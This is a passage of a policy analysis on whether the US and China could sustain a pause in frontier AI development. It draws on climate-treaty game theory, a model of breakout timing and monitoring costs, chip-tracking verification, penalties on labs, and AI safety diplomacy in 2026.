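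The punishment for cheating also has to be believable. Abraham and colleagues' model relied on a threat to race permanently after any breach, but after a breach both countries would rather resume cooperating than carry out the threat. Barrett instead proposes making the cheater cooperate alone for a while. With two countries and the payoffs above, the punisher gets 3 during that period, compared with 2 when both cooperate, so it has no reason to forgive early. In an AI agreement, the cheater would pause while the other country caught up. This could work only if the breach had not already given the cheater a decisive lead.

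Barrett finds that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving also stops them from breaking it, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. But his model assumes that everyone can see who is cooperating, whereas a lab can train an AI system in secret.

### Can a lobby help an agreement?

Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, find that an industry that profits from pollution can help bring its government into a treaty. In their model, each country has a business lobby, which benefits from emissions, and an environmental lobby, which suffers from them. Governments first decide whether to join, then the lobbies offer them money, and finally the governments set emissions.

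Joining a climate agreement commits a government to deeper emissions cuts. The business lobby then has more to lose and pays more to weaken the cuts, so a government that values contributions has an extra reason to join. If governments give contributions and public welfare equal weight, every country joins once the business lobby represents at least 62% of the benefits from emissions. Members still emit less than outsiders, but the lobby's influence raises emissions everywhere. Giving contributions more weight lowers total emissions only if there are few countries or the environmental lobby is stronger than the business lobby.

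The order of events matters a great deal. If lobbies can make their payments depend on whether the government joins the agreement, the government can no longer use membership to extract money from business. A stronger environmental lobby then leads to a larger agreement and lower emissions.

AI now seems closer to the second version, since labs are already lobbying over whether there should be limits at all. If a government signed a pause before the labs could organise against it, the first version would apply, and the labs would then spend their money lobbying for exemptions.

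Habla and Winkler (2011), in *Political influence on non-cooperative international climate policy*, show that lobbying can also backfire. In their model, two countries decide whether to create a shared market in emission permits, which both must approve. A lobby that gains influence over its own government also changes what the other government does, and this can push both countries towards the arrangement the lobby likes less. Similarly, if American labs that opposed a deal became so powerful that Beijing expected an all-out American race without one, Beijing might want a deal more.

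In this model, it makes no difference whether one lobby or several represent an interest, as long as all of them contribute. If the same is true of AI, fragmentation may have less effect on what a government agrees to than on whether it can carry out the agreement.

Countries also have a reason to choose negotiators who worry less than the public does. In Habla and Winkler (2015), *Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets*, each country gains by appointing an agent who cares no more about environmental damage than its public does, and often less. When both countries do this, an international permit market becomes less attractive to at least one of them, which may explain why such markets are rare.

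### Gan's agreement clock

We can learn little from the pollution models about how long an agreement can last. Gan (2026) studies this question in *Agreements Have a Clock* for a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The danger is a breakout, in which one country secretly resumes development.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower learns less from it as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

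The leader has those 12 months to discover a breakout and respond. This time shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply and the gap in capability stays the same, because computing power doubles every six months. A breakout that started at month 12 would catch up with the leader in 8.6 months, and one that started at month 24 would do so in 5.7 months.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A country therefore complies if it thinks inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. The shorter the response time, the more monitoring this takes.

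Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's baseline cost, that budget buys enough monitoring only if the response time is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
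|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never can |
| The other country takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research provides 59% of its early progress, instead of 19% | 2.5 |
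| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps the agreement hold by making the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement hold at least until month 31.8, the last point at which it can be assessed in the model. A breakout begun after that would not have time to succeed before the pause is due to end at month 36.

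Gan uses the model to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040. The pause would have to hold more than three times as long as the baseline agreement does, so Plan A would need better terms.

### How far to trust the dates

The response time shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values that countries place on survival and on controlling AI. Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, and a 12-month advance is decisive, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

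The level of danger matters even more. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause. Gan's simulation of the race gives 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, restarting is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than restart, so it cannot deter one. Safety research gradually makes a restart less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the countries gain too little from pausing to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

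The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower broke out would still finish first, at month 39.6. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that their access reveals no military secrets. Even when monitoring is just good enough to deter a breakout, one that happened anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Racing from the start also remains an equilibrium, so both countries could do that instead.

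### What changes with several labs on each side?

Gan treats each country as one player and does not model labs and governments together. The analysis below extends Gan's model by inference, and nobody has tested the extension.

A country with several labs has more sites to inspect than one with a single national project. In Gan's model, the agreement cannot begin if monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times the baseline, so if inspecting three labs cost twice as much as inspecting one project, the countries would never agree to pause. The cost might rise by less if the labs rented space in the same data centres.

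Having more labs also makes it more likely that one will break the agreement without its government's knowledge. If two governments each had a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10%. With ten labs at the same 5% each, it would be 40%. A single lab would have less computing power than its whole country, but this would slow it only a little. By Gan's figures, a lab with 56% of the follower's computing power would catch the leader in 13.5 months instead of 12, because most of its early progress would come from diffusion.

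A lab may also be harder to deter than a country. Suppose a lab gets 1 if it complies, 3 if it breaks out successfully and 0.5 if inspectors catch it in time. It will comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 80%, compared with 32% for a country. In Gan's model, reaching the higher figure takes about four times as much monitoring. Adding a penalty of 4 for labs that are caught would lower the required chance to 31%. Penalties on firms could therefore replace a lot of expensive inspection.

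After a breach, the other country would have to decide whom to punish, and it might not be able to tell whether the government had cheated deliberately or had failed to control one of its labs. If it blamed the government for every rogue lab, one reckless company could end the agreement, but accepting every excuse would invite cheating.

One solution is to give the accused government a short deadline to shut the project down and let inspectors confirm it. A government that missed the deadline would be treated as the cheat. But the other country would lose time while it waited. A one-month deadline would have the same effect as a one-month delay in restarting, and would move the limit in Gan's model from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

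Rivalry between labs in the same country could make violations easier to detect. A lab that obeys the limit has a strong motive to report a domestic competitor that doesn't, and it may notice when that competitor hires unusual staff or buys chips. Employees may also report their own employers. Employees of a single national project could do the same, but the project would have no domestic rivals to report it.

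Even rare tips about secret projects could be valuable. In Gan's model, the countries need 0.067 findings a month to deter a breakout at month 24 of the pause, but will pay for only 0.056. Free tips would close that gap if a secret project produced one every seven and a half years on average. The tips would have to be true, though, and a lab could gain by falsely accusing a competitor. They would also have to reach the other government. A Chinese researcher who needs permission to travel may find it hard to tell foreign inspectors anything, and an American one might fear prosecution for revealing secrets.

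### Inspecting chips instead of companies

An agreement could avoid some of these problems by limiting computing sites, whoever uses them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a system in which governments ban training runs above a certain size and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. Inspectors would then need to find the chips, so the number of labs would matter less.

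This is feasible now because a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in a few large data centres. Barnett expects it to become harder. Smugglers could hide chips, and governments might refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Labs might also learn to train one model across many small clusters.

More efficient training is a particular problem because inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,300 a year from now at the slow rate and fewer than 170 at the fast one.

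A limit on training has to take effect before anyone trains the models it is meant to prevent. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy, and a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few.

Limits on chips could also slow the decline in Gan's response time, which shrinks only because computing power keeps growing during the pause. If both countries stopped adding chips, the response time would stay roughly constant. This would be a much bigger sacrifice than pausing research, since labs also use new chips to serve customers.

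Cheaper monitoring may depend on the two countries developing it together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge verification methods and shared protocols to be suitable for joint research. American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Other safety research carries more risk because it can make models more capable or reveal sensitive information. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it safer but also more useful. The matched safety research in Gan's model could therefore undermine a pause if the countries chose these riskier topics.

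### Penalties, trade and signals of restraint

Penalties on firms have limits. A company cannot pay a fine larger than its total assets, and liability for a catastrophe is useless if no one is left to sue. An agreement could instead require each government to punish its labs for a breach before any harm occurs, by seizing the lab's chips or prosecuting the executives responsible. The other government could see whether it did. Punishing its own leading lab would be more convincing than a statement of regret, because the government would be giving up something valuable.

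Trade measures are more useful against outsiders. Barrett points out that such measures deterred free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, and that the Kyoto climate agreement had no equivalent. An American or Chinese AI lab might move its training to a third country with plenty of electricity and no limits on training. The two governments could refuse to sell chips to that country or to buy AI services from it. Their trade threats against each other would carry less weight, because Washington already restricts chip sales to China. Washington could offer to relax those restrictions in return for compliance, but more chips would also make a Chinese breakout faster.

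A country might also try to make its rival less afraid of losing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their main concern is that a frightened rival might attack first. But the same reassurance could support a pause, since a country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to break it.

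A promise does not reassure a rival if an aggressive government would make it too. A more credible signal is one that an aggressive government would be unwilling to send, such as a public commitment that would damage its reputation if broken. Patell and Guest warn that the power from advanced AI might be so great that no damage to reputation could outweigh it, and that a government's intentions can change when new people take office. They think complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is certain that America will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. A rival that doubts either point would be easier to reassure.

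They also address the objection that companies, rather than the government, are building the technology. They answer that the government would be the one to use it against another country, and that foreigners may not distinguish between the two anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. This answer works well for a promise about what an army will do, but less well for a promise to pause research, which a company could break by itself.

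### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China had made one concrete promise about AI before 2026. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government needed a lab's consent, because each controls its own nuclear forces.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"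 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House also said the leaders would use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

None of this limits what labs do. Under a later agreement, a government could still use the incident channel to report a rogue lab before the other side found out and assumed the worst. But political support for going further looked weak. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation. It also covered his announcement of the voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, so he was accepting promises from American firms while refusing to seek matching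 ones from China.

Six countries and ten companies signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

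The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic thus made an international commitment that the US government had not, which shows that labs can join an agreement without waiting for their government. But no government is obliged to hold them to it. Signing was easy because the Call requires little, much as Barrett's theory would predict. A promise to slow down would put the signers at a far greater disadvantage while Google and Meta remained free to race.

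Two proposals later in November aimed for wider membership. On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

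Barrett's model suggests that an agreement among so many countries would either require little of them or lose members. But most countries have no lab near the frontier, so they would give up little by supporting a pause between the two that do, the United States and China. They could refuse to host labs that tried to avoid the pause by relocating, and they could supply inspectors whom both countries might trust more than each other's.
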